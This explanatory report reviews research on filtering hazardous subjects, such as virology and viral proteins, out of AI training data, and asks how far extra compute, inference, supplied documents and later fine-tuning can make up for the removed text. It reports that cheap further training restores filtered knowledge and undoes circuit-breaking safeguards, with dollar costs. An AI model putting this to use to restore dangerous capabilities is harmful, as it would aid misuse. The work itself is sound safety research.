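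The removable modules held up better, with a ratio of 0.60. The researchers suspect that once a module has specialized in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports a similar effect for a related method. A model trained with that method on 144 million tokens of missed text reached the same loss on the forget domain as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest models compared had only tens of millions of parameters. With ordinary filtering, the model learns from all of the missed text.

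### Can general ability replace specialist text?

Compute can also help by making a model learn faster, so that it needs less text on each new subject. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tested this with Rust, a programming language. The researchers filtered Rust out of the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the filter missed about 259,000 tokens. With only that much Rust to learn from, the model still wrote programs that compiled (the computer accepted them as valid code) 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model.

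The researchers then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered data. It closed half of its gap in accuracy on Rust documents after 9.4 million tokens, of which about 21,000 would have been Rust. The unfiltered model, trained from scratch, had needed 450 million tokens of the same data to reach that accuracy. Counting the Rust that the filter had missed, the filtered model needed 28% as much Rust text as the unfiltered model to reach it. It needed 13% as much to close three quarters of the gap and 18% as much to close nine tenths.

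General training reduced the amount of specialist text the model needed by a factor of roughly four to eight, but the model still needed some. The gap stayed large until Rust text was added back to the training data. The figures may be slightly off, because these models were trained on 55 of the 290 Rust test documents.

General ability can make up for missing Rust data relatively easily because Rust has much in common with other programming languages, which the filter left in the training data. A model that understands loops and functions in one language mainly needs to learn the syntax for them in another. Hazardous knowledge probably involves both reasoning, such as interpreting laboratory results, and recall of specific measurements. General ability should help more with the reasoning.

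Other research suggests that large models make good use of small or diluted amounts of text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, cites a finding that larger models benefit more when test questions accidentally end up in their training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters that remove low-quality web pages. With enough compute and a limited supply of text, the best models were trained without any filter, and large models with enough training performed well even when junk was added. If large models can learn from the useful text in a poor-quality mix, they may also learn more than small models from a few hazardous documents among millions of harmless ones. But a quality filter removes pages on every subject, so this study doesn't show that a model can do without the pages on one particular subject.

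Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow, up to some size, and then works worse because very capable models can learn from the few examples that slip through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists whether larger models will need more extensive filtering as an open question. Neither scaling study found such a reversal, but both used models that learn slowly compared with current commercial ones, so they were unlikely to find one even if it exists.

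### How far are these tests from the largest models?

The largest openly documented test of filtering a hazardous subject out of training data is still the one by O'Brien and colleagues, which used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model by the six-operations rule. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, which is some 22,000 times as much. Counting repeated calculations raises the test's figure to 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP per model and lowers the ratio to about 16,000.

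Newer tests have been smaller. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens without harmful documents, but its filter targeted harmful text in general rather than one subject. *DETER* (2026) repeats medical token filtering in models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, as a comparison for another method. The 7-billion-parameter Rust model would have needed more than 36 million tokens per step, several times the usual number for a model its size, to pass 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP in its first 15,000 training steps. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest protein model with about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

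The table compares the largest filtered language models from four of these studies, using the six-operations rule.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4.0 × 10^20 | 1,300,000 |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 99 billion | 3.0 × 10^21 | 170,000 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 3 billion | 500 billion | 9.0 × 10^21 | 56,000 |
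| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 22,000 |

The evidence for a widening gap is further from commercial scale than the factor of 22,000 suggests. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so their result can't show a trend. The evidence for a trend comes from the first two studies in the table. Rathi and Radford's models cover roughly a 900-fold range of compute, and the largest would need another 1.3-million-fold increase to match Grok 4. Roland and colleagues' models cover about a 10,000-fold range, and the largest would need another 170,000-fold increase. In both cases, the trend would have to continue over a larger increase in compute than the researchers tested.

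Roland and colleagues say they have not checked whether their trend continues at the scale of the largest models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the removable modules in any Claude model, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

Companies may already have relevant evidence. OpenAI, for example, filtered the data for gpt-oss. But O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that no developer that reported filtering for safety had described its method, said how much data it removed, or precisely measured the filter's effect on the model's abilities.

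## Does the same hold for models trained on biological sequences?

Filtering affects these models much as it affects text models, and extra compute has not made up for the missing data. In the most thorough study so far, a 375-fold increase in compute improved performance on viral proteins about a third as much without viral training data as with it. On other proteins, the filtered model improved almost as much as the unfiltered one. A third is still a large improvement on a subject the model never trained on, but proteins from very different organisms obey many of the same physical rules, and a model can learn some of these rules without viral data.

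### What the models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. During training, a protein language model such as ESM-2 sees proteins with some letters hidden and predicts them from the rest. It gradually learns which amino acids can replace each other and which positions in the chain depend on each other. Biohub, which released the newest ESM models in 2026, hopes that training on the sequences of all life will teach a model the rules by which proteins fold.

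A genome language model trains on DNA, which has only four letters. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute developed with NVIDIA and others, predicts the next letter of DNA much as a chatbot predicts the next token. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* explains that the main difference between protein models and genome models is that protein models learn from individual sequences, while genome models also learn how neighbouring genes relate to each other. According to NVIDIA, Evo 2 can process up to about a million letters at once, enough for many genes.

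ESM-2 and Evo 2 can't hold a conversation. ESM-2 was never trained on English text, so nobody can ask it what a protein does. It only produces probabilities, and a biologist has to know how to use them. Suppose the model gives the usual amino acid at one position in insulin a probability of 60%, and a certain replacement 0.5%. Researchers would score this mutation as ln(0.005 / 0.6) ≈ −4.8, a low score, which predicts that the replacement would damage the protein. Such a model "knows" about a protein only in the sense that its predictions about the protein are good.

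Viral proteins are easier to identify than text about virology, which can appear in articles about other subjects. Public databases record which organism each protein came from, so a developer can look up the viral ones instead of training a classifier to recognize them. But some non-viral proteins closely resemble viral ones, so a model can still learn about viral proteins from the data that remains after filtering.

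### Why the models are small

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports that the largest version of the protein model ESM3 has 98.5 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The largest Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters, and *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a training set of 9 trillion DNA letters. If the model trained on each letter once, the rule of six operations per parameter per letter gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 470 times the ESM3 figure and 230 times the Evo 2 figure. Most biological models are far smaller than these two.

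One likely reason is a shortage of data. Hayes and colleagues assembled about 770 billion unique tokens for ESM3, covering protein sequences, structures and descriptions of function. Beam, the open chatbot model from Reflection AI, had 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. A biological model also has a much narrower range of uses than a chatbot, and can be useful to a laboratory even when it is small enough for the laboratory to run itself.

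Small models are easy to share and modify, and their developers usually release the parameters publicly. Developers can't monitor what people do with a downloaded model, so many rely on leaving sensitive sequences out of the training data. Because these models are small, low training compute is also weaker evidence of low risk. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models.

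### Five sizes and four filters

The UK government's AI Security Institute published the study by Maiwald and colleagues in October 2026. The researchers trained models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes (8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters) on a public collection of about 49.5 million proteins. Similar proteins share a single entry in this collection, so it contains few near-copies.

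They also trained models on filtered versions of the collection. Each filter removes everything that the narrower ones remove.

| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
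| All viruses, and non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, whatever its size or filter. If the proteins average around 300 amino acids, that is about 20 passes through the collection. The largest model used 375 times as much compute as the smallest, entirely because it had more parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the models on three tasks:

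- **Predicting hidden amino acids.** They measured loss on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that they had kept out of training, along with close matches.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** They used 217 laboratory experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. Each experiment had measured how well many altered versions of one protein worked. The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of these versions and the laboratory's.
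- **Predicting contacts.** A protein folds up, so amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. The researchers checked how well the model's internal signals revealed which ones do.

The table shows how filtering changed the results on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Rise in loss, all viruses removed | Rise in loss, similar proteins removed too | Change in mutation score, all viruses removed |
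|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1.5 × 10^19 | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 6.6 × 10^19 | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 2.8 × 10^20 | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 |

The effect grows with model size, as it did for text models. A rise of 0.173 in loss means the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model. The changes in mutation score are too small to distinguish from chance in the three smallest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

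When the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data, loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. Contact prediction improved by 0.6 points for the largest model. Training on viral proteins evidently does little to help a model with other proteins.

### How much did compute achieve without the data?

The mutation scores allow the cleanest comparison. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196. The same increase in size raised the score by only 0.071 for models trained without viruses:

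0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36%

On non-viral proteins, the two gains were 0.232 and 0.231, and Maiwald and colleagues put the filtered model's gain at 99% of the unfiltered model's. The filtered model therefore scaled well on these proteins, so a flaw in its training can't explain why it fell behind on viruses.

The 95% confidence interval for the 36% figure is wide, from 13% to 60%, mostly because there were only 31 viral experiments. (The interval for the 99% figure is 96% to 103%.) The filtered model should have made nearly all of the viral gain if compute alone determined what a model knows, and almost none of it if only training on viruses mattered. The interval for the 36% figure excludes both 100% and 0%.

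This table gives the viral mutation scores relative to the smallest filtered model. The scores don't establish that 36% of the large model's knowledge of viruses comes from compute and 64% from data.

| | Trained without viral proteins | Trained with viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million parameters | 0 | −0.001 |
| 3 billion parameters | +0.071 | +0.195 |

Adding viral data did not improve the small model. Extra compute without viral data improved performance by 0.071. The remaining 0.124 of the gain appeared only when a large model was trained on viral data, so we can't attribute it to compute or data alone. This is what the intermediate position predicts, but the results also show that a model can gain some of the capability from data on related subjects.

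Training for longer had a similar effect to adding parameters. Over the last third of training, loss on viral proteins fell by 0.037 for Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered 650-million-parameter model, but by only 0.010 for the one with the broadest filter. The gap in loss between the two models grew at every checkpoint, from 0.058 early in training to 0.147 at the end. These runs were less than a third as long as the original ESM-2 runs, so full-length training would probably have made the filter look more effective.

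The researchers had the resources for only one training run for each combination of size and filter, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. They also tested only one design, ESM-2, which predicts viral proteins poorly compared with other protein models. A design that learns more from viral data might lose more without it. Filtering the training data could affect some newer protein models less, because they look up related sequences while making a prediction, and the user can supply the sequences that the filter removed.

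### Most of the loss falls on one family

These averages combine very different results for different viruses. In the largest model trained without viruses, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss across families with at least 20 test proteins. Retroviridae made up 18% of the viral test proteins but only about 3% of the viral proteins that the filter removed.

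The mutation results are similarly lopsided:

| Viral family | Experiments | Average change in score at 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae (influenza viruses) | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae (viruses of bacteria) | 5 | −0.010 |
| All 31 viral experiments | 31 | −0.124 |

Maiwald and colleagues are confident of a loss only for Retroviridae. The interval for Flaviviridae, which is based on only three experiments, runs from a large loss to a slight gain. These two families account for about three quarters of the total change, so the average of −0.124 poorly describes almost every family in the table.

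A filter can substantially reduce a model's average score on viral proteins while hardly changing its performance on a particular virus of concern, so the average can mislead anyone who uses it to judge a safeguard. At 650 million parameters, 82% of the rise in loss came from viruses that infect humans but do not appear on official lists of dangerous pathogens. The listed pathogens accounted for about 5%, and influenza A, which the study counted separately, for 0.3%. These shares partly reflect how many proteins of each kind were in the test, but the average rise per protein was also about a fifth as large for the listed pathogens.

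A small loss could mean that the filtered model learned about the family from other proteins and so still has the ability. It could also mean that the unfiltered model never learned much about the family, in which case neither model has the ability.

The largest unfiltered model performed clearly better on Retroviridae than on any other family, so filtering could do the most damage there. Its loss was 1.05 on Retroviridae and 1.64 on the next best family. It typically gave the correct amino acid a probability of around 35% for Retroviridae and 19% for the next best family, compared with 5% for an even guess among 20. Across 30 groups of viruses, filtering generally did more damage where the unfiltered model had been better. The correlation was only moderate, at about 0.5, so the unfiltered model's performance can't fully explain the damage.

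### What carries over from other proteins

The rest of the explanation is probably transfer, meaning that training on one kind of protein improves predictions about another. The most direct evidence comes from the broadest filter, which removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins because they resembled viral ones. This raised the largest model's loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086, which is 1.5 times the increase from removing the viral proteins themselves. The models with 8 million and 35 million parameters showed no measurable difference. Larger models seem to learn more from related proteins, so some transfer may be measurable only in larger models.

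How much carries over also depends on the task. In the two largest models, filtering hurt predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness, meaning how well it does its biological job. This makes sense because a protein has to hold its shape whether or not it comes from a virus, and a model can learn what makes proteins stable from those of bacteria or yeast. What a viral protein needs to do inside a host is more specific to viruses. But only six of the viral experiments measured stability, and they used different proteins from the fitness experiments, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

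In another test, Maiwald and colleagues further trained the largest models on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's score on a held-out set of viral experiments rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved, so the gap between them narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091. Training on harmless data therefore improved the filtered model's performance on viral proteins but left most of its disadvantage in place.

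Transfer between viral families seems weak. When the researchers removed only human-infecting viruses, or only viruses of eukaryotes, from the training data, the 650-million-parameter models' predictions got worse for the removed families but hardly changed for the others. So a model needs data from a viral family, or from very similar proteins, to become good at that family. A developer who wants to limit what a model learns about one family can therefore remove that family's data without much harm to the model's performance on others, but shouldn't expect the filter to protect against families left in the data.

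*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence against explaining difficulty by exposure alone. It tested whether viral proteins are hard for protein models to predict just because the models trained on so few of them. The test used cellular (non-viral) proteins released after the training of ESMC, a 600-million-parameter model, so the model couldn't have trained on them. If exposure were the main factor, these proteins should have been nearly as hard to predict as viral ones. They were slightly harder to predict than older cellular proteins but much easier than viral proteins.

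This shows that exposure to the exact protein matters less than exposure to proteins like it. A newly discovered bacterial enzyme probably has thousands of relatives in the training data, while a viral protein may have few. Each relative provides part of what a model needs to predict the protein. A vaccine's storage temperature is different, because a document either states it or doesn't, and knowing the temperature for another vaccine hardly helps. To estimate what a filtered model will know, a developer has to count the relatives left in the data as well as the sequences removed.

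### The cost of restoring what the filter removed

Maiwald and colleagues also measured how much compute a filtered model needs to regain the lost performance when it is trained on the removed sequences. For the largest model with the broadest filter, matching the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins took 14 × 10^18 to 24 × 10^18 FLOP. They convert this to 12–20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, costing $47 to $79. The range is wide because they tested this model at only four points during the extra training.

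Pretraining the model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the share is

(14 × 10^18) / (5.7 × 10^21) ≈ 0.25%

at the low end and about 0.4% at the high end. Restoring its mutation predictions took less, about 5 × 10^18 to 7 × 10^18 FLOP, judging by a second collection of viral experiments.

These figures may be the strongest evidence in the study that data was the limiting factor. Increasing compute 375-fold without viral proteins left the model well short of the unfiltered one, whereas training the filtered model on viral proteins was enough to match it with less than half a percent more compute. The filtered model already had the capacity and general knowledge of proteins, and lacked only the viral sequences.

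Larger models need more extra training to make up for the filtering. At 650 million parameters it took between 4.1 × 10^18 and 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and at 150 million it took less than 0.5 × 10^18. The researchers had expected larger models to need less, because they learn more from each protein. Larger models do learn more from each protein, but filtering also leaves them further behind, and this outweighs the faster learning. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The obstacle would be the total cost in dollars, since the extra training took about the same share of pretraining compute at 650 million parameters (0.33–0.37%) as at 3 billion.

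The 80-dollar figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. That is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it would be less reasonable for data that few people can get. Maiwald and colleagues see this as a reason to control access to the most sensitive sequences as well as filter them.

### What the makers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 excluded

ESM3-open is a 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3 that the company EvolutionaryScale released for researchers to download. Its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the model was trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, without data related to viruses or some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Hayes and colleagues searched for anything that resembled the listed sequences and removed 10.6 million entries across all their datasets, well under 1% of the total.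 ESM3 also accepts keywords describing what a protein does, and they deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 because of links to viruses or toxins.

They then compared ESM3-open with an unfiltered model trained with the same compute.

| Test | Unfiltered | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, 28 viral experiments | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mutation effects, 189 non-viral experiments | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure prediction, viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

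The first two rows are Spearman correlations. The third is an accuracy score that would be 1 for a perfect structure.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that ESM3-open has essentially no knowledge of how the tested viral families evolved, although its score of 0.17 might suggest that it kept more than half of its ability on viral mutations. They note that a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature does equally well, without any information about the particular protein. The gain that Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models made from compute alone may also have been mostly general knowledge of such replacements. Their largest model with the broadest filter scored 0.141 on its held-out viral experiments, although these were a different selection, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

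Performance fell much less on structure prediction than on mutation prediction. This fits the idea that models can learn the rules of folding from other proteins, but mostly cannot learn from them which mutations a viral protein can tolerate.

Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, including every human virus, from its training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on how to govern such models, reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions of human viral sequences and its performance on related tasks. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, attempts to generate sequences for the excluded viruses produced only random DNA.

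Later tests have found that further training on excluded genomes can improve some of Evo 2's abilities, but nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so we don't know how much the filter weakened the model. For ESM3, both versions exist. The filtered one, ESM3-open, scored 0.28 lower on viral mutations than on non-viral ones, but the unfiltered one also scored 0.18 lower, so the filter caused only about 0.1 of the difference. Some of Evo 2's weakness on human viruses could likewise be because viruses are hard to predict.

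## By what other routes can a model obtain what was removed?

A model trained on filtered data can still get a missing fact by inferring it from related material, reading it in a document supplied with the question, or learning it in later training. Extra compute helps with all three, but the information has to come from some text.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

Filtering removes documents that state a fact, but other documents may contain clues to it. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can combine such clues in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They gave five real cities made-up names, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on distances and directions between these cities and well-known ones. The training documents never gave the five cities' real names, and each well-known city was at least 2,000 km from the renamed city it was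 paired with.

Suppose one document gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Paris is that far from Sydney, but so is every other point on a large circle that passes close to Halifax in Canada. Another document gives the distance from City 50337 to Nairobi as 6,500 km. Only two points fit both distances, one near Paris and one in the open Atlantic off West Africa. Only the first can be a city, so the two documents together are enough to identify Paris, although neither mentions it by name.

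After training on about 5,000 of these statements for each hidden city, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also connect the city to what they had learned in pretraining. When the researchers asked what people eat there and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, which suggests that the inference took place during training, not while the model was answering.

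The models were unreliable even on such simple problems. In another task, they trained on the inputs and outputs of hidden arithmetic rules and could usually state a rule like "add 14", but they struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed rules, GPT-3.5 picked out the right pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly. A third task involved biased coins. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, and the models' answers tended in the right direction but were not very accurate. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

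More compute probably helps. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, and its average error on the distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. But the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, so Treutlein and colleagues say that only a more careful comparison could establish the effect of scale.

Later research has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they train on later. It also describes work by Betley and colleagues (2025), whose models could describe a behaviour they had learned only from examples. Describing one's own behaviour is quite different from working out a laboratory measurement, and neither finding shows how the ability grows with compute. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old,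 so their failures are weak evidence about what the largest current models can infer.

### What a model can work out and what someone has to observe

How much a better reasoner could infer depends on the kind of fact. Pentane, hexane and heptane belong to a family of compounds whose boiling points rise fairly steadily with the size of the molecule. Pentane boils at 36 °C and heptane at 98 °C. Hexane is between them in size, so a model that had never trained on its boiling point could guess the midpoint of 67 °C, which is 2 °C below the true figure.

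By contrast, no general law gives the year in which a small town opened its library. If the training data shows only that the library opened at some point in the twentieth century, and every year is equally likely, the best possible guess will be right 1% of the time. In general,

best possible accuracy = probability of the likeliest answer, given everything in the data

where the probability is the one that a perfect reasoner would assign. Compute can bring a model closer to this ceiling, but only more data can raise it. For City 50337 the ceiling was close to 100%, and GPT-3.5 was well below it. For the library it is 1%, and a model a million times larger couldn't do any better.

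Hazardous knowledge probably includes both facts that a model can infer and facts that it can't. A capable model might work out general principles from ordinary textbooks, but nobody could have predicted many laboratory findings without doing the experiment. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained showed a similar split, with filtering damaging predictions of stability less than predictions of how well a viral protein does its job. Inference is therefore a bigger problem for a filter meant to remove general understanding than for one meant to remove particular results.

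A narrow filter that removes only the documents stating a fact leaves in place the clues from which a model could infer it. Treutlein and colleagues mention descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as a possible source of clues. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of documents, most of them probably off-topic, so it must have removed many clues along with the facts. This could be one reason it lowered scores more than the extra-weak filter did.

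### Reading the answer in a supplied document

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what happens when a filtered model gets the missing information along with the question. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP removal corpus and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

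The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine supplied information with what it already knows. Even so, the filtered models could clearly understand and use text on the removed subject.

Solved example questions did not make up for the facts missing from the filtered models' training data. With 16 solved WMDP questions in the prompt, but no text containing the answers to the new questions, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one.

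The ability to use a supplied text seems to come from general training, and so to depend on compute. Among the chat models of 2024, scores on QuALITY, a test that supplies a long passage, tracked compute as closely as scores on WMDP biology did. The abstracts were unusually easy to use because each model received exactly the right one, with no irrelevant or misleading text around it. A real search returns a mixture of useful, useless and contradictory pages. A 6.9-billion-parameter model might handle that mixture badly, and a much larger one would probably do better.

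O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a technique that alters a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtered models with this safeguard resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract. However, every safeguard failed when the researchers both supplied text and trained the model further on the subject.

### Does it matter if a person could run the same search?

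O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool is likely to add little danger, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This argument works well for their own test. Its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the right abstract, so anyone who had found that abstract would hardly need a model to read it.

The reply is less convincing for agents, models that can use tools and carry out many steps on their own. A clinic manager with a search engine can look up a vaccine's storage temperature, but planning deliveries to fifty remote clinics might mean finding and comparing hundreds of equipment manuals, road reports and weather records. Even if all of these documents were public, an agent that did the work in an hour would be a great help to the manager. Similarly, an agent could help someone who has access to dangerous papers but doesn't know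 which ones matter, can't follow them, or lacks the time to reconcile them.

The reply assumes that the model is no better than its user at finding, understanding and combining documents. That assumption was reasonable for the small models in this study, which the researchers had not fine-tuned as chatbots or agents, but it is much less so for a capable agent working for a novice. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test any agents, so their results can't show how large the difference is.

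Filtering may still slow an agent down, because background knowledge helps it choose search terms and recognize important results, but the evidence on this is thin. In Meta's comparison of open models, searching a collection of papers raised scores on LitQA2 considerably, so models can evidently look up many details that they haven't stored. How much a filtered agent can find then depends largely on which documents it can search. If the key paper isn't among them, more compute won't help the agent find it.

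O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps control of its model could filter dual-use biology out of the training data, put the removed material in a database, and let only trusted users' sessions search it. A vetted vaccine researcher would then get good answers, while anyone else using the same model would get little information on the subject. This wouldn't work for a model that people can download, because they can supply their own documents.

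### What the 10,000 steps showed

Anyone with a copy of a model can also train it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on papers from the removal corpus for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjusting the parameters) and 305 million tokens, and they report that the models resisted this training. But Maiwald and colleagues cite the same study as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to that much training. The two accounts disagree about whether the models had caught up by the end of the test.

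The original curves support the first account. O'Brien and colleagues write that every model's WMDP score rose, but that the filtered models were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. They define resistance as staying below the unfiltered model's score after the extra training. So 305 million tokens is the amount they tested, and full recovery would have taken more.

The unfiltered model also improved, so a filtered model could have matched the unfiltered model's original score while remaining behind its new one. The definition of resistance doesn't specify which score counts. If it means the new one, the two accounts disagree less than they appear to.

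The result is more impressive because the filtered models didn't catch up even though the extra training used the ideal source, the collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues still expect a filter to delay recovery rather than prevent it.

Other studies have observed full recovery. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, strictly filtered models eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss on the removed subject. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models also recovered, using less than half a percent of their pretraining compute. The models in these studies were smaller or of a different kind, and the studies mainly measured loss, which can recover before a model can answer difficult questions.

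### Why cheap recovery is evidence for data

The later training in *Deep Ignorance* used very little compute. Since the model was the same size in both stages, the share of compute is just the ratio of the token counts:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

Comparing chip-hours gives about the same result. Pretraining one model took about 15,600 chip-hours, while Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the later runs took about 10 on a slightly newer chip. At $5 an hour, the later run would cost $50.

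Adding 0.06% more compute raised the filtered models' scores because the extra training used the text that the filter had removed. This makes filtering look easy to undo, but it is also evidence for the importance of data. If the models had scored poorly because they lacked compute, such a small increase should have made no visible difference.

A second experiment rules out the extra compute as the cause. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the later training in the same way with ordinary Wikipedia text in place of the biology papers, and the filtered models' WMDP scores did not improve. The amount of further training was similar in both cases, so this is another fixed-compute test, carried out after pretraining instead of during it.

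By contrast, the Wikipedia text quickly raised the scores of models protected only by circuit breaking. The text had nothing to do with hazardous biology, so it can't have taught them the answers. The knowledge must have been in the models all along, and the safeguard had only suppressed it. The filtered models had no suppressed knowledge to recover, so they had to learn the subject.

Rathi and Radford found a similar difference in medicine. They compared filtering with RMU, a method of making a trained model forget a subject. To catch up with the unfiltered model, their 1.8-billion-parameter models needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token removal. Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

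The two groups seem to disagree about whether larger models need relatively less later training. Rathi and Radford found that the amount needed shrank as a share of pretraining compute, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it tended to grow as a share of pretraining tokens. This may be partly because they scaled pretraining differently. For example, a model with ten times the parameters might need three times as many tokens to catch up. In Rathi and Radford's setup, that model would also have had ten times the pretraining data, so the share of compute would fall to three tenths of what it was. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens, so the share of tokens would triple.

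Compute still matters in this kind of recovery, because the larger protein models learned faster from each step of later training. Pretraining gives a model general knowledge that helps it learn a specialist subject, so a few hundred million tokens would teach much less to a model that had never trained on anything else.

### The cost of finding the data

The $50 estimate covers only the compute, for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much of a barrier, since anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands, but they expect the data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that a good collection of papers for later training could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert work. At $20,000, the data would cost 400 times as much as the compute.

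This comparison could be wrong in either direction. The WMDP papers came from a public database, so a person who knew what to look for might easily collect similar ones. Truly hazardous material would be harder to find, and choosing it would take more expertise. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody has a good understanding of how the effort put into collecting such material affects what a model learns from it.

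Missing data is much less of an obstacle to changing a model's behaviour than to changing its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues (2025), one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After further training on examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. It was also considerably more likely to comply when the prompt contained such examples. Agreeing to a request requires no rare facts, so a model can learn to do it from a few examples that contain no specialist information. The researchers caution against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

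### What developers add themselves

A developer can also put removed knowledge back by accident. After the main phase of pretraining, developers train their models on specialist documents, exam questions, sample conversations and synthetic text, which a filter that covers only the original web pages would miss.

Relevant material can be concentrated in one part of the training data. In the final phase of training in *Deep Ignorance*, scientific papers made up about 23% of tokens. The extra-weak filter used the same rules in both phases but removed about twice the share of documents in the final phase as in the main one. A collection as large as the one O'Brien and colleagues used for later training would have been 0.6% of the final phase's 50 billion tokens. A developer could easily overlook a collection that small in a large purchase of textbooks or journals.

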